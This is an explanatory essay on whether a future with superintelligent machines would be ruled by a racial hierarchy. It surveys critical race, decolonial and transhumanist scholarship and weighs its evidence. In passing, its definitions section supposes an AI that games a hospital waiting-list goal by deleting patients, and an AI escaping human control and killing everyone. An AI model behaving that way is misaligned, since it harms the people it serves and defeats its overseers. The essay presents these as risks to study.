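# Would a future with superintelligent machines be dominated by a racial hierarchy?

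## What does the claim say, and what would make it true?

Some scholars of race and technology argue that a future with superintelligent machines would preserve the existing racial hierarchy or make it steeper. They work mostly in critical race theory, which studies how laws, institutions and habits of thought keep racial inequality in place, and in decolonial thought, which traces present-day power relations to European empire. Other writers find the idea confused, or expect race to lose its meaning among the beings that might exist in such a future. Much of the disagreement comes from the wording, because "the future would be dominated by a racial hierarchy" can mean at least four different things. Evidence for one is often weak evidence for the others.

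### Superintelligence, posthumans and the goals of AI

A superintelligence is a mind that greatly exceeds human ability in nearly every domain. *How Does Artificial Intelligence Pose an Existential Risk?* (Vold and Harris, 2021) takes this definition from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. It covers a system that could outdo the best human physicists, generals and novelists, but not a program that only beats every human at Go. The best-known account of how a superintelligence might arise comes from I. J. Good, who argued in 1965 that a machine better than humans at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines. It could therefore build a successor smarter than itself, and the successor could do the same.

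A posthuman need not be a machine. *Muslim, Not Supermuslim* (Ali, 2024) quotes Bostrom's definition of a posthuman as a possible future being whose basic capacities exceed ours so far that it would no longer be clearly human. The word covers enhanced descendants of present people, human minds copied from the brain and run as software, and machine minds that humans make and that come after them.

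Transhumanism is the view that people should be free to use technology to exceed human limits, or that they should aim to do so. Cryonics, the freezing of bodies in the hope that later science will revive them, is one of its oldest practices. In *Transhumanism*, Farman (2022) says that free-market individualism dominates the movement, at least in Silicon Valley, but that the movement also includes socially progressive members, such as the sociologist James Hughes, and a proposed Black transhuman liberation theology.

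Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its designers or users intend or, in a more demanding sense, what is good. If a hospital tells a system to shorten its waiting list and the system deletes patients from the list, alignment has failed. Value specification is the part of alignment that states or teaches what the system should aim at and whose values count. In the hospital, somebody has to decide which patients should come first, however intelligent the system is. Vold and Harris describe the orthogonality thesis, which holds that a system's intelligence and its goals are logically independent, so a very capable system could in principle have almost any aim, including a racist one.

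An existential risk, in the narrow sense, is a risk of human extinction. An asteroid like the one that wiped out the dinosaurs is the standard example. Vold and Harris point out that most definitions are broader and also include outcomes that permanently and drastically curtail humanity's potential.

### Race, racialisation and racial hierarchy

For most of its history, the word "race" meant a supposed biological division of humanity into a few groups, each with its own inherited physical and often mental traits. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Race* reports a strong scientific consensus that such sharply separate races do not exist, although some philosophers still defend looser biological groupings. Race is real as a social category, and it varies from place to place. For example, someone Americans see as Black might not count as Black in Brazil.

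Racialisation is the process by which people assign a race to a group, a person or a thing, and treat it accordingly. Hochman (2018), in *Racialization*, defines it more strictly for groups, requiring that people come to see the group as a major biological lineage that members belong to by descent. He discusses Muslims after the attacks of 11 September 2001. People now often apply the label "Muslim" to anyone with ancestry in a country where Islam is significant, though few speak of a "Muslim race".

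People racialise machines too. In *Robots and Racism*, Bartneck, Yogeeswaran and colleagues (2018) adapted a standard psychological test in which participants quickly decide whether to shoot a figure that may be armed, adding robots racialised as Black or White. Participants largely agreed on each robot's race, and their reaction times showed "shooter bias" towards the Black robots as well as towards Black people. The study tested how people see robots, so it is not evidence of how a robot would rank people.

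A racial hierarchy is a lasting order in which power, resources or moral standing depend on assigned race, as in South Africa under apartheid. In *Rethinking Racism*, the sociologist Eduardo Bonilla-Silva (1997) writes that the race at the top tends to get better pay and jobs, the leading place in politics, and a reputation for being smarter or better looking, and is often able to set the boundaries between itself and other races. He identifies such an order by a gap in life chances between the races, and the wider the gap, the more racialised he considers the society.

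White supremacy is one kind of racial hierarchy. The American Sociological Association (2023) defines it as the ideology and practices that underpin white people's political, economic and cultural domination of those whom society considers non-white. In this literature, whiteness is a social position that people treat as the human norm, and skin colour alone does not determine who holds it. Bonilla-Silva notes that light-skinned European immigrants to the United States went through a period of being "not-yet White".

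### Four versions of the claim

The claim about ideas is that visions of the posthuman future are racially ordered. This could be true because the imagined heirs of humanity are nearly always white, or because the abilities that writers want to extend are the ones Europeans once denied to the peoples they colonised. Silva and Oduro argue along these lines in *Whose Safety?* (2026). They draw on the theorist Sylvia Wynter, who holds that the modern West treated one kind of person, the white bourgeois man, as representing all of humanity. They also draw on Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres, who link eugenics to "TESCREAL", an acronym for seven movements, from transhumanism to longtermism.

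The claim about succession is that posthumans and ordinary humans would be divided along racial lines. Ali states it most briefly, arguing that an old division between white "humans" and non-white "subhumans" is turning into one between white "transhumans" and non-white "humans". Because Ali describes a shift already under way, the argument also belongs partly to the claim about ideas.

The claim about machines is that advanced AI systems would themselves rank people by race, like a medical system that puts Black patients lower in the queue even though nobody told it to. The claim about power is that the people who control such systems would use them to keep or build a racial order.

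One of these claims can be true while another is false. A government that rules on behalf of one racial group could order an AI system with no racial preferences to track a minority, refuse their loans and report their meetings. If the system obeyed, the claim about power would be true and the claim about machines would be false. A chatbot might instead value the lives of one race above those of another, in a society where nobody lets it decide anything. The claim about machines would then be true, at least of that system, but the claim about power may well be false. The claim about ideas could also be true on its own, if every film and company brochure pictured the minds of the future as white but cheap enhancement then reached everyone alike.

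Bonilla-Silva's theory gives a reason to take the last case seriously. He speaks of a racial order only where racial talk goes together with actual relations of subordination between races, whereas some historians treat the talk alone as proof. By his standard, no amount of racially loaded writing about superintelligence would be enough to show that a racial hierarchy will follow.

### What "dominated" adds

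A racial hierarchy dominates a society only if race is one of the main things that organise it, so that a person's race strongly predicts what they own, whom they must obey and how long they are likely to live. If the presence of some racism were enough, the claim would be close to trivial, because almost any society that carries today's inequalities forward will contain some.

Bonilla-Silva's own term, "racialized social system", is less demanding, since it covers any society that race partly structures. He includes Brazil and Cuba, where he thinks class interests may take precedence over racial ones. A future that resembled his picture of those countries would be unjust and racialised, but calling it dominated by race would overstate race's role. The segregated American South, Nazi Germany and apartheid South Africa clearly were dominated by race. The historian George Fredrickson calls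 them "overtly racist regimes" in an essay for *Race: The Power of an Illusion* (2003). He adds that racism can persist, and even flourish, without the explicit support of the state, so the absence of racial laws in a future society would not rule out domination by race.

Sociologists usually isolate the effect of race by comparing people of the same class and gender. Bonilla-Silva accepts this method but warns that it leaves out why a race is over- or under-represented in a given class to begin with. This omission matters for the claim about succession. Suppose that cognitive enhancement is very expensive and most rich families are white. A researcher who compares only people of equal wealth will find no racial gap in access, but most enhanced people will still be white. By Bonilla-Silva's reasoning, this is still a racial pattern. A critic could answer that wealth determines access and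 race is merely correlated with wealth. Both descriptions fit the facts, and the choice between them probably depends on how the difference in wealth arose and whether anything still keeps it in place.

### The conditions for the strong reading

On the strong reading, a racial hierarchy dominates the long-run future. Four conditions must then hold together, and race must matter enough to count as a main organising fact:

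- Survival: people or their successors still exist, on the lower rungs as well as the upper ones.
- Sorting: race still divides them into groups.
- Ranking: the groups stand above and below one another in power, resources or moral standing.
- Permanence: the ranking lasts.

A racial hierarchy requires more than one racial group to survive, a condition that is easy to overlook. Vold and Harris reconstruct the argument that an AI system might escape human control while pursuing goals unrelated to human values. If that killed everyone, no hierarchy of any kind would remain. A future in which one group had exterminated all the others would not contain a racial hierarchy either, although it would result from the worst racial crime in history. Fredrickson's definition of racism includes attempts to eliminate a group, so racism can destroy a hierarchy that it created.

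A split between enhanced and unenhanced people would create a racial hierarchy if it followed existing racial groups, or if people came to treat the two sides as separate lineages that people are born into. If neither happened and people of every ancestry were on both sides, the hierarchy would be based on capacity rather than race, even though Ali cites commentators who see transhumanism as the pursuit of "a new race".

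Philosophers disagree about whether sorting people into races and ranking those races are separate conditions. Sally Haslanger defines races partly by their privileged or subordinate position, so on her view a society that still has races also ranks them. Chike Jeffers thinks races could outlast racism as cultural groups of equal standing. If Jeffers is right, evidence that posthumans would still recognise races would not be enough to show that they would rank them.

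A racial hierarchy is permanent if the gap between groups lasts, even if the rules that maintain it change. Bonilla-Silva argues that in the United States, the practices that kept Black people subordinate changed from open to covert while the gap in life chances remained. An extreme form of permanence is value lock-in, in which one set of values governs society and can no longer be changed. This would happen if, for example, the rulers of an apartheid state found a way to prevent reform permanently.

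The four versions need different parts of this list.

| Version | What makes it true | What the strong reading adds |
|---|---|---|
| Ideas | Present-day visions of the future order people by race; no condition about the future is needed | People build what they imagine, and all four conditions hold |
| Succession | Survival on both sides of the line between posthumans and humans; sorting; ranking | Permanence |
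| Machines | Survival, sorting and ranking, with an AI system doing the sorting and ranking | The system has the power to impose its ranking on society; permanence |
| Power | Survival, sorting and ranking; controllers who want a racial order, and AI systems that obey them | Permanence |

The claim about power can be true only if alignment succeeds in the narrow sense that machines follow instructions, because a ruler cannot build a racial order with machines that ignore the ruler's orders. Work that makes AI systems more obedient could therefore lower the risk of extinction but also raise the risk of a lasting racial hierarchy if people who want one control those systems.

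The four conditions don't require white people to be at the top. Most of the literature assumes they would be, which is a reasonable starting point given who held power over the past five centuries. Fredrickson's definition of racism doesn't specify a dominant race, and one of his early cases is sixteenth-century Spain, where Christians discriminated against the descendants of converted Jews. Membership of the top group can also change, so a hierarchy that lasted for centuries might end up with a ruling race that nobody today would recognise. Bonilla-Silva, in *We Need to Talk About Kevin (and Jessica)*, suggests that some Asian Americans, Latinos and others may be becoming white through marriage, education and political choice.

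Ali and Silva and Oduro are among those who make some version of the claim. Truthdig's *Nick Bostrom, Longtermism, and the Eternal Return of Eugenics* comes closest to a forecast, warning that global inequality would worsen if powerful actors in rich countries carried out the longtermist programme. Longtermism is a movement that gives great moral weight to the far future. On the other side, Quillette's *The White of the AI* (2021) responds to Stephen Cave and Kanta Dihal, who had argued that people mostly imagine intelligent machines as white. It replies that AI is essentially the automation of mathematics and logic. An essay in Gizmodo defends human enhancement, arguing that the moral community once grew beyond white male property-owners and can grow again to include posthumans.

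## Why do some scholars see the posthuman as a continuation of white supremacy?

Syed Mustafa Ali, a computing scholar at the Open University in Britain, argues in several papers that the old racial line between "human" and "subhuman" would not disappear but move upwards, to separate the posthuman from the human. Stephen Cave and Kanta Dihal of the University of Cambridge reach a related conclusion by studying robots, films and stock photographs, though their work mainly supports the claim about ideas.

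### How "Man" came to stand for humanity

Ali builds on Sylvia Wynter's idea that the modern West lets one kind of person, whom she calls "Man", stand for all of humanity. Wynter (2003) calls this "overrepresentation" in *Unsettling the Coloniality of Being/Power/Truth/Freedom*. Similarly, a medical textbook that described only male bodies and called them "the human body" would make every female body look like a departure from the norm.

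Wynter traces the history of the idea of Man. Medieval Christians in western Europe judged people by faith and contrasted true Christians with heretics, infidels and idolaters. Renaissance humanists then redescribed the human being as a rational creature and a subject of the state. This first version, "Man1", lasted until the eighteenth century. Europeans saw the peoples whose land they seized in the Americas and the Africans they enslaved as its irrational opposite. The Spanish royal historian Ginés de Sepúlveda thought Spaniards differed from indigenous Americans almost as much as men differ from monkeys. In the second version, "Man2", which Wynter thinks is still with us, biology defines the human, and people of African descent are seen as "dysselected by Evolution".

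Ali's argument relies on a pattern in this history. The measure changes from faith to reason to biology, but some group is always ranked lower. Wynter would keep the idea of the human, but she wants a new description of it that no longer takes Man as the model. She also grants that the invention of Man helped to make the natural sciences possible.

Wynter describes a gradual move from a religious order to a secular one, but Ali (2024) argues in *AI and/as Racialised Political Theology* that race never stopped being a theological idea. He looks for its origins in the Crusades (begun in 1095), in which Christian Europe defined itself against Muslims. In 1550 and 1551, Sepúlveda and the missionary Bartolomé de Las Casas debated the treatment of Native Americans at Valladolid. Ali cites the historian Tomaž Mastnak, who finds that the figure of "the Turk" shaped how both men reasoned, although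 neither was arguing about Turks.

### From subhuman and human to human and transhuman

Ali (2017), in *Transhumanism and/as Whiteness*, first set out the argument in a short conference paper. He extended it in 2019 to fears of an AI apocalypse, and in 2024 to AI itself. It runs roughly as follows:

1. From the sixteenth century, if not earlier, Europeans defined "the human" in their own image and placed non-Europeans below it.
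2. Their justification changed from religion to philosophy, then to science and later to culture, but Europeans stayed on top.
3. Colonised and racialised people challenged this definition, and so did academics who call themselves "critical posthumanists" and reject European man as the standard for humanity. Being human became a less secure mark of white superiority.
4. The challenge makes many white people feel that their position is under threat.
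5. Transhumanism, whose members are mostly white and Western, offers a new position above the human.
6. The line between subhuman and human therefore becomes a line between human and transhuman. Non-white people gain full entry to humanity just as humanity becomes the lower rank.

The process resembles a private club that has to open its doors to everyone, after which the old members build themselves a lounge upstairs.

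Ali calls the fourth step "White Crisis", a concept he takes largely from the geographer Alastair Bonnett. In such a period, non-white people increasingly contest white dominance and white people respond with anxiety. Ali's older examples include Lothrop Stoddard's 1920 book *The Rising Tide of Color*, which warned of a threat to white world supremacy. He sees Donald Trump's first election, the Brexit vote and the rise of the far right as one response to a new crisis. He sees transhumanism as a less visible response to the same crisis, one that places posthumans above humans rather than trying to restore the old division between peoples, as white nationalists do.

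Ali calls the repeated redrawing of this line "algorithmic racism". The phrase usually refers to biased software, such as a program that gives Black loan applicants lower scores, but Ali means it as a metaphor. A computer can run the same procedure repeatedly on new inputs, and he thinks Western societies have done something similar with race. His argument could therefore be right even if every AI system in use treated all races equally.

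By 2024 Ali had shifted his focus from transhumanism to AI. He disagrees with Yarden Katz, a systems biologist at Harvard Medical School, who describes AI as a tool that serves white supremacy and copies its form. Ali thinks AI may instead be an adaptation of whiteness itself. Drawing on the scholar Dilan Mahendran, he argues that AI is based on computation, computation is based on rationality, and Western thought sets both against race. White people who merge their identity with AI would then be seeking what Ali calls "the God-spot", the position at the top of the hierarchy from which a ruler makes the law without being bound by it.

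Ali qualifies the argument behind this bold conclusion. He says White Crisis is one of many causes of transhumanism and makes it feel urgent. In 2019 he wrote that apocalyptic talk about AI should at least be seen as a rhetorical strategy for keeping power. If it is only rhetoric, the claim about ideas could be true even if no posthuman ever exists, but the claim about succession would be false. He also suspected at the time that enhanced people were a greater threat than independent machines.

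In the 2024 essay, he claims more than these limits allow when he writes that the shift to the transhuman is "intended to maintain" the racial order. A resemblance between two hierarchies can't establish that intent, which requires evidence about motives, such as letters, interviews or the reasoning behind funding decisions.

### Why people imagine white machines

*The Whiteness of AI* (Cave and Dihal, 2020) collects four kinds of evidence that the English-speaking West usually pictures intelligent machines as white. The first is humanoid robots. Popular research models such as Nao and Pepper have white casings, and Sophia, a talking robot that Saudi Arabia made a citizen in 2017, has the face of a white woman. Chatbots and voice assistants have no faces, but their accent and vocabulary can suggest a race. The paper repeats the scholar Ruha Benjamin's story of an Apple employee who worked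 on English dialects for Siri. When he asked about African American English, his boss replied that Apple products were for "the premium market".

For stock images, they ran two Google searches in April 2020, using an anonymous browser so that their search histories would not affect the results. "Artificial intelligence" mostly returned brains and circuits, plus two pictures of white people's hands and two of white robots. "Artificial intelligence robot" returned far more white machines. In film and television, white actors play the Terminator, RoboCop and the artificial humans of *Blade Runner*, and voice the bodiless computers in *2001: A Space Odyssey* and *Her*.

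The film evidence is the strongest of the four because the actors' race is clear. The robots are harder to interpret. Cave and Dihal cite experiments by Bartneck and colleagues, but those researchers had tinted their robots to match human skin, so the results don't show that people see race in plain white plastic. Cave and Dihal also quote Riek and Howard, who wrote that the vast majority of lifelike robots have "Asian or Caucasian" features, which fits poorly with a pattern of whiteness alone.

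Cave and Dihal offer three explanations. The simplest is that white designers treat whiteness as the default and reproduce it without thinking. Cave and Dihal consider this insufficient, because the same industries have often made their aliens non-white, which habit alone would not explain. Ming the Merciless, the villain of *Flash Gordon*, is an East Asian caricature, and critics saw Jar Jar Binks of *Star Wars* as a West Indian one.

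Cave and Dihal's second explanation is that people associate the qualities of AI with white people. They borrow the sociologist Joe Feagin's term "white racial frame" for the stereotypes, stories and images that keep white people at the top. In this frame, white people are seen as having intelligence, professional standing and power. AI researchers often describe their goal as general intelligence, and Cave and Dihal connect generality to Wynter's Man, whose particular way of thinking is treated as universal. They add that white audiences imagine the superior beings who might overtake them as improved versions of themselves. This would explain why the rebels in *Blade Runner* are white, even though the story is modelled on a slave revolt.

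The last explanation is that AI would let white people imagine a utopia without any people of colour, even as servants. Wealthy people owe much of their leisure to the work of working-class women of colour, but a machine that could do all unwanted work would replace them. Cave and Dihal cite the literary scholar Jennifer Rhee, who noticed that advertisements for household robots show white middle-class families enjoying the time the robots free up. They also cite Ali on White Crisis, which they describe more narrowly as the fear that other races will outbreed white people. In their view, AI appeals to people with this fear because it offers a kind of offspring without sex or childbirth.

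Ali expects non-white people to remain as the lower rank, whereas in the white utopia they have disappeared. The utopia would therefore have no racial hierarchy, since a hierarchy requires the lower-ranked group to still exist.

### Variety among white machines

Shelley Park, a philosopher at the University of Central Florida, accepts that AI is mostly white but finds the account too uniform. In *More than Skin Deep*, Park (2021) argues that writers and illustrators imagine AI as a solitary white male mind, while companies sell it as an attentive white woman. Park points out that many robots and voice assistants resemble idealised daughters, wives and secretaries rather than the men who design them. In the stock images, however, 14 of the 18 robots look like men, and several are posed like Rodin's *Thinker*.

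She adds that some white machines aren't intelligent. The ageing robot Odi in the television series *Humans* malfunctions and forgets things, and the audience feels sorry for him. Others don't count as white in the idealised sense, such as the false Maria in *Metropolis*, whom the film surrounds with Orientalist and antisemitic imagery. Park also doubts that more diverse casting would help much. A Black actor, James Earl Jones, voices Darth Vader, but this only gives the dark side of the Force a Black voice and doesn't change the story's imperial outlook.

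In *Race and AI*, Cave and Dihal (2021) agree with most of this and restate their claim as an asymmetry. White characters can be geniuses, thugs, mothers or fools without being taken to represent all white people, while characters of colour get a few stereotyped parts. Their main example is *Ex Machina* (2014), in which an engineer builds a series of female androids. Ava, who is white, is eloquent and clever enough to trick a man into freeing her. Kyoko, who is East Asian, cannot speak and serves the engineer as a maid and sexual partner. Jasmine, an earlier Black model, appears briefly without a head.

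This version is better than the original because it is consistent with Park's examples but could still be proved wrong. A researcher could take every film android of the past fifty years, have people who don't know the hypothesis classify its role, and check whether the non-white androids have a narrower range of roles. Gerd Bayer, a later commentator in the same journal, gives a reason for doing this in *Whiteness and Colourblindness* (2022), complaining that an essay on race in robot films gave too little credit to the range of identities in those films.

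Changing the pictures is harder than it sounds, because many of these machines are servants. The philosopher Robert Sparrow warned that giving robot servants non-white features would repeat old racist ideas about who should serve whom, yet leaving them white preserves whiteness as the norm. Cave and Dihal consider three ways out of this dilemma:

- Designers could avoid human features altogether. This has a cost, since one study found that people felt closer to a chatbot whose avatar shared their race, and the effect was especially strong among Black participants.
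- Storytellers could criticise the stereotype openly, as *Westworld* does when Maeve, an android played by a Black actress, escapes the role her owners gave her and leads a revolt.
- Film-makers could cast people of colour as powerful machines, as in *Outside the Wire* (2021), where a Black actor plays a clever and morally complex android soldier.

They also accept Park's point that white robots don't free anyone from dependence on people of colour, who still do much of the work of making the machines, but out of sight. A white utopia that doesn't need their labour is therefore a fantasy.

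### What could count against these arguments

Cave and Dihal's exchange with Park includes a disagreement about the Terminator. Park sees Schwarzenegger's exaggerated muscles as a sign of dark savagery, while Cave and Dihal see them as the product of planning and discipline, and so as a sign of the white mind's mastery over flesh. Neither side says what would settle the matter. Cave and Dihal acknowledge this difficulty. They describe their methods as qualitative and quote a scholar who says that studying whiteness means working with evidence "more interpretive than tangible".

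A hostile critic in Quillette reads that admission as a licence to "go nuts with imagination", mocks a dataset of 39 images, and compares white plastic robots to bathtubs and fridges. That comparison is a fair objection to some of the robot evidence. But the critic also accuses Cave and Dihal of leaving out *Westworld*, which they mention as an exception. The critic counts only the pictures they printed, and ignores their long list of films and the experiments on racialised robots.

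Ali's argument is harder to test. He says his reading holds whether transhumanists are egalitarians or libertarians, so their politics cannot count against it. In *Muslim, Not Supermuslim* he calls non-white transhumanists "the exception that proves the rule", so their existence cannot count against it either. Dates don't help test the argument, because Ali finds White Crisis both in the decades around 1900 and in the 2010s, and the antiracist struggles of the 1960s fall between them. A movement founded at almost any time in the past century would therefore be close to a crisis.

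Katz's theory has a similar problem. In a Literary Hub excerpt from his book *Artificial Whiteness*, he argues that AI, like whiteness, has no stable content and changes to serve those in power. This account fits both the military research of the 1950s and the experts of the 2010s who criticised racial bias in AI, because Katz treats their criticism as an adaptation to social movements. He does make one claim that others could check, that these experts helped to sustain mass incarceration. If their work had led courts to jail fewer people, he would have to revise his account.

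The history of "the human" is also consistent with more than one future, so we cannot tell from it which to expect. In Ali's version, white people move up and become the machine, so a superintelligence would be a ruler. He mentions a rival view, which he attributes to Neda Atanasoski and Kalindi Vora, in which white people stay in the position of the human and machines replace non-white people in the position of the subhuman. A superintelligence would then be a servant.

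Researchers could still test two of Ali's steps. If White Crisis draws people to transhumanism, then white people who feel that their group is losing status should find it more attractive than other white people of the same age, income and education do. A survey could check this. The sixth step would fail if enhancement technologies spread early and cheaply through Africa and South Asia. Another difficulty with this step is that nobody is posthuman yet, whereas Sepúlveda was comparing living Spaniards with living Indigenous Americans. For now, the line between human and transhuman separates people only by what they hope for, and it is unclear whether race would outlast such a change of body.

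### Does a mostly white movement serve white people?

Ali's most concrete evidence is the racial makeup of the transhumanist movement. He cites a 2013 survey in which 85.4% of transhumanists described themselves as white, 3.3% as Asian, 1.0% as Black and 10.0% as multiracial. In 2017 he looked at the website of Singularity University, a Silicon Valley organisation he considers one of the leading transhumanist groups, and found that 82% of its faculty speakers were identifiable as white.

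These figures show who joins the movement but not what it does. A birdwatching society could have the same proportions without helping white people stay in power. Ali anticipates this objection and allows that the movement's make-up may not be enough to determine its political direction. He responds by placing the movement within the longer history of whiteness. But the figures were supposed to support that history independently, and if they count as evidence only when combined with it, they add little.

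The figures are more convincing as evidence that the movement's priorities may be racially biased, which would require no plan to preserve white supremacy. People tend to notice the problems that they and their friends have, so a movement with almost no Black members could easily focus on living for centuries and overlook today's gap in life expectancy between Black and white people. To show that the movement works for white people as a group, Ali would need evidence about its effects, such as who receives its money and who would get its treatments first. Evidence that eugenics shaped its goals would also be more useful to him than the race of its members.

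### Do pictures of AI change outcomes?

Cave and Dihal predict three harms from white images of AI. Such images could strengthen the association between whiteness and intelligence, which would influence who applies for jobs in AI and whom employers hire. They could lead the public to rank machines above people of colour, so that officials would be even more willing to trust a computer's decision about a Black applicant over the applicant's own account. They could also focus concern about automation on white professionals, although marginalised workers are likely to lose more.

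The studies that Cave and Dihal cite support the first link in these chains. Strait and colleagues, for example, collected online comments on videos of three female androids and found that the Black and East Asian ones each received more than twice as many dehumanising comments as the white one. But this study measured how people treat robots, whereas the predicted harms are to humans. Cave and Dihal present the second harm as speculation and call for further investigation of all three.

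Researchers could test whether such images lead to discrimination by giving loan officers identical recommendations from an assistant with either a white-sounding or a Black-sounding voice, then recording how often the officers overrule it when the applicant is Black. A large difference between the voices would be evidence that they do, but only in lending today. The strong reading would also require evidence that the effect persists for generations, even though a company can change an assistant's voice with a software update.

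Large numbers of people in India and China work in AI, which counts against Cave and Dihal's fear that images of AI as white could help to keep the workforce racially homogeneous. Quillette notes that Singh was the most common surname among researchers with papers accepted at a 2021 conference on fairness in AI. One conference is weak evidence, and a field can have many Asian researchers but almost no Black ones. A theory that divides the field into white people and everyone else will miss that difference between Asian and Black researchers.

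### Chinese AI and the "Supermuslim"

Chinese AI is a smaller problem for Cave and Dihal's argument than for Ali's, because Cave and Dihal limit their claim to the English-speaking West. How Hollywood casts androids doesn't depend on who develops AI in China. But the limit also makes their argument less informative about the future, since the engineers who build a superintelligence may have grown up watching other films.

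Ali divides the whole world, placing white Europeans and their descendants on the transhuman side of the new line and everyone else on the human side. But if a Chinese laboratory built the first superintelligence, or a Chinese programme enhanced China's citizens first, many non-white people would be on the transhuman side. Ali's own example of power above the law does not fit this division either, because he names the United States and China together as states that block a treaty against autonomous weapons.

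He could reply that China would be taking over a role that Europeans created. His discussion of India suggests this answer, because he describes Indian transhumanism as something like a regional dialect within a "global language of white Transhumanism". On this view, whiteness is a position that people of any ancestry can occupy. His theory could then still hold, but its prediction would change. There would still be a hierarchy, and it might be just as cruel, but white people would not be at the top.

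*Muslim, Not Supermuslim* applies this reasoning to *Muslim and Supermuslim* (2020), in which Roy Jackson argues that Islamic philosophy, poetry and mysticism can contribute to transhumanism. Jackson compares the "Perfect Human" of the poet and philosopher Muhammad Iqbal with Nietzsche's *Übermensch* and with the transhuman, and he wants Islam "to be taken seriously". Ali argues that this means taken seriously by transhumanists, and he concludes that Jackson's project assimilates Islam into a white movement, whether or not Jackson intended it to.

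Several of Ali's objections hold up without any theory of whiteness. He says that in the Sufi tradition a person approaches perfection by purifying the heart, so equating this with uploading a mind to a computer misreads the tradition. He also notes that Nietzsche endorsed a hierarchy of races, which Iqbal would have rejected. Jackson borrows Bostrom's principle that people should have "wide access" to enhancement, and Ali replies that wide access isn't necessarily fair. If only half of humanity could afford an enhancement, access would be wide but might still follow racial lines.

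The charge of assimilation is weaker, because it is hard to see how any Muslim transhumanist could escape it. Using the movement's existing ideas would count as assimilating, and bringing new ones would count as helping the movement absorb them. The Black transhuman liberation theology that Farman mentions would presumably meet the same objection. Ali ends by hoping for "Islamicate futures, technological and otherwise", but he doesn't explain how a Muslim programme of radical enhancement could belong to such a future without becoming, by his definition, white.

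## Would race still matter among posthumans?

Ali expects the racial line to move upwards as some people become posthuman. That can happen only if people keep sorting one another by race after technology has changed their bodies, and some transhumanists doubt they would.

### The case that race would dissolve

People usually judge someone's race by appearance and by what they know or guess about ancestry, but technology could make appearance a poor guide. In *Will Transhumanism Change Racism in the Future?*, the transhumanist and US presidential candidate Zoltan Istvan (2016) wrote that gene editing might let people change their skin colour completely within 15 to 30 years, and eventually from moment to moment. In virtual worlds they can already look however they like. Istvan thought skin colour might soon stop being the main theme of racism, though he expected new bigotry against robots.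 Transhumanists call the right to make such changes "morphological freedom", which Bostrom describes in *In Defense of Posthuman Dignity* as broad discretion over which enhancements to apply to oneself.

Ancestry could also become a poor guide to race. A machine mind that engineers train from scratch has no parents. An emulated mind, or "em", is a software copy of a particular human brain, so it has a human original but was never born and has no natural body. Ems would still keep some connection to race, because each one starts with all its original's memories. The em of a man who grew up under apartheid would remember apartheid, and so would every copy of that em, long after the last human witness had died.

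New divisions might also crowd out racial ones. In *The Age of Em*, the economist Robin Hanson (2016) expects ems, which are computer emulations of human brains, to divide by region, age, sex and wealth, as people do now. He also expects them to divide by how fast they run, whether they remember the human era, and how many copies of them exist, but he does not list race.

Some psychological evidence supports the idea that another division could replace race. In *The Content of Our Cooperation, Not the Color of Our Skin*, participants had to recall who had made which comment. People who sort speakers by race tend to confuse speakers of the same race. The speakers wore identical grey shirts but belonged to two charity groups, and race did not predict membership. When their comments made the groups relevant, sorting by race fell by almost half for male speakers and disappeared for female ones.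 The researchers infer that people notice race because it usually predicts who is allied with whom. *Can race really be erased?* notes that another team failed to replicate an earlier version of this effect, although its results leaned in the expected direction. Even if the effect is solid, it depends on alliances that cut across race, and race would predict alliances very well if the enhanced all came from one racial group.

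### Hughes on "human-racism"

James Hughes, one of the movement's progressives, argues that rights should not depend on species any more than on race. In *Humanism for Personhood, and against Human-Racism*, Hughes (2004) calls people who think rights belong to biological humans as such "human-racists". He bases rights on personhood, meaning the capacity for thought, feeling and conscience, and would extend them to any person, "ape, human, posthuman or machine". He accepts that foetuses and permanently unconscious people would then not count as persons.

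Hughes's main opponents are the bioethicists George Annas and Lori Andrews, who proposed a treaty that would make inheritable genetic modification a crime against humanity. Annas fears that posthumans would regard ordinary people as an inferior subspecies and enslave or slaughter them, which he calls "genetic genocide". In *Beyond The Human Race*, Hughes replies that humanity has no clear boundary, because our ancestors interbred with Neanderthals and we share most of our genes with other species. He calls humanity an "imagined community", the historian Benedict Anderson's term for a nation, whose members feel a comradeship that hides the inequality among them. He compares people who worry about a war between humans and posthumans to sixteenth-century peasants imagining the twentieth century as a struggle between monarchists and "post-monarchists". He expects the real division to be political,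 between those who want everyone to have enhancement and those who side with the corporations and governments that withhold it.

This is a good argument that posthumans *should not* rank people by race, but it gives little reason to think that they *will not*. Tests of mental capacity also have a bad record. As Wynter's history shows, Europeans justified conquest by saying that the conquered lacked reason. Hughes answers that they were wrong about the facts, because women and Africans had the same capacities as white men. But enhancement could create real differences in capacity. Hughes therefore needs personhood to be a threshold, so that someone ten times cleverer than her neighbour gains no extra rights. His definition allows this, but a society of enhanced people could raise the threshold to exclude the neighbour. If most people without access to enhancement belonged to the racial groups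 that are poor today, the division Hughes predicts would also be partly racial.

### Race as a technology

In *Race as Technology* (2017), the literary scholar Holly Jones and the philosopher Nicholaos Jones give a reason to expect racial hierarchy to survive changes to the body. They define a technology as any tool that people can use deliberately and skilfully to produce, change or control something, and an industrial technology as one that also needs a community to divide up the labour of supplying it on a large scale. They classify racial hierarchy as an industrial technology, like the car.

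They distinguish a technology's grounds, which bring it into existence, from its conditions, which determine what effects it has. The grounds of a car include steel, engineers and assembly lines, while its conditions include roads, petrol stations and traffic law. The grounds of race include human bodies as raw material, the politicians and police officers who sort those bodies, and the laws they work with. The conditions include segregated housing and the stereotypes that news and entertainment media spread.

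The distinction explains how a person's race can change while their body stays the same. Coleman Silk, in Philip Roth's novel *The Human Stain*, grows up in a Black family and lives as a white Jewish man. The grounds that make him Black remain, but he lives under the conditions that white people enjoy. A man who travels from New Orleans to Brazil may go from Black to white because the grounds differ there. Jones and Jones conclude that race isn't fused with the body, and they reject theories that treat racialised people as cyborgs, in whom biology and technology are inseparable.

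If a person's race can change without any change in their body, perhaps race could also survive a change of body. Jones and Jones do not draw this conclusion in the 2017 paper, which is about the present-day United States. Their theory suggests that racial sorting depends on human bodies, so in a world of software it would have to stop unless something else took their place.

In *Race, Technology, and Posthumanism*, Jones and Jones (2020) suggest that another kind of difference, such as where people come from, could take the place of race. They imagine a small town in Alabama where several families arrive from Florida, most of them Catholic, and give supporters of school vouchers a local majority. To keep power, the leaders of the school board persuade the town that Floridians are by nature irrational and dangerous and can never become Alabamians. The leaders have made something like a race,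 even though no visible trait separates the two groups. Jones and Jones think this technology for dividing people will probably go on shaping future societies, even if other kinds of difference replace race as we know it.

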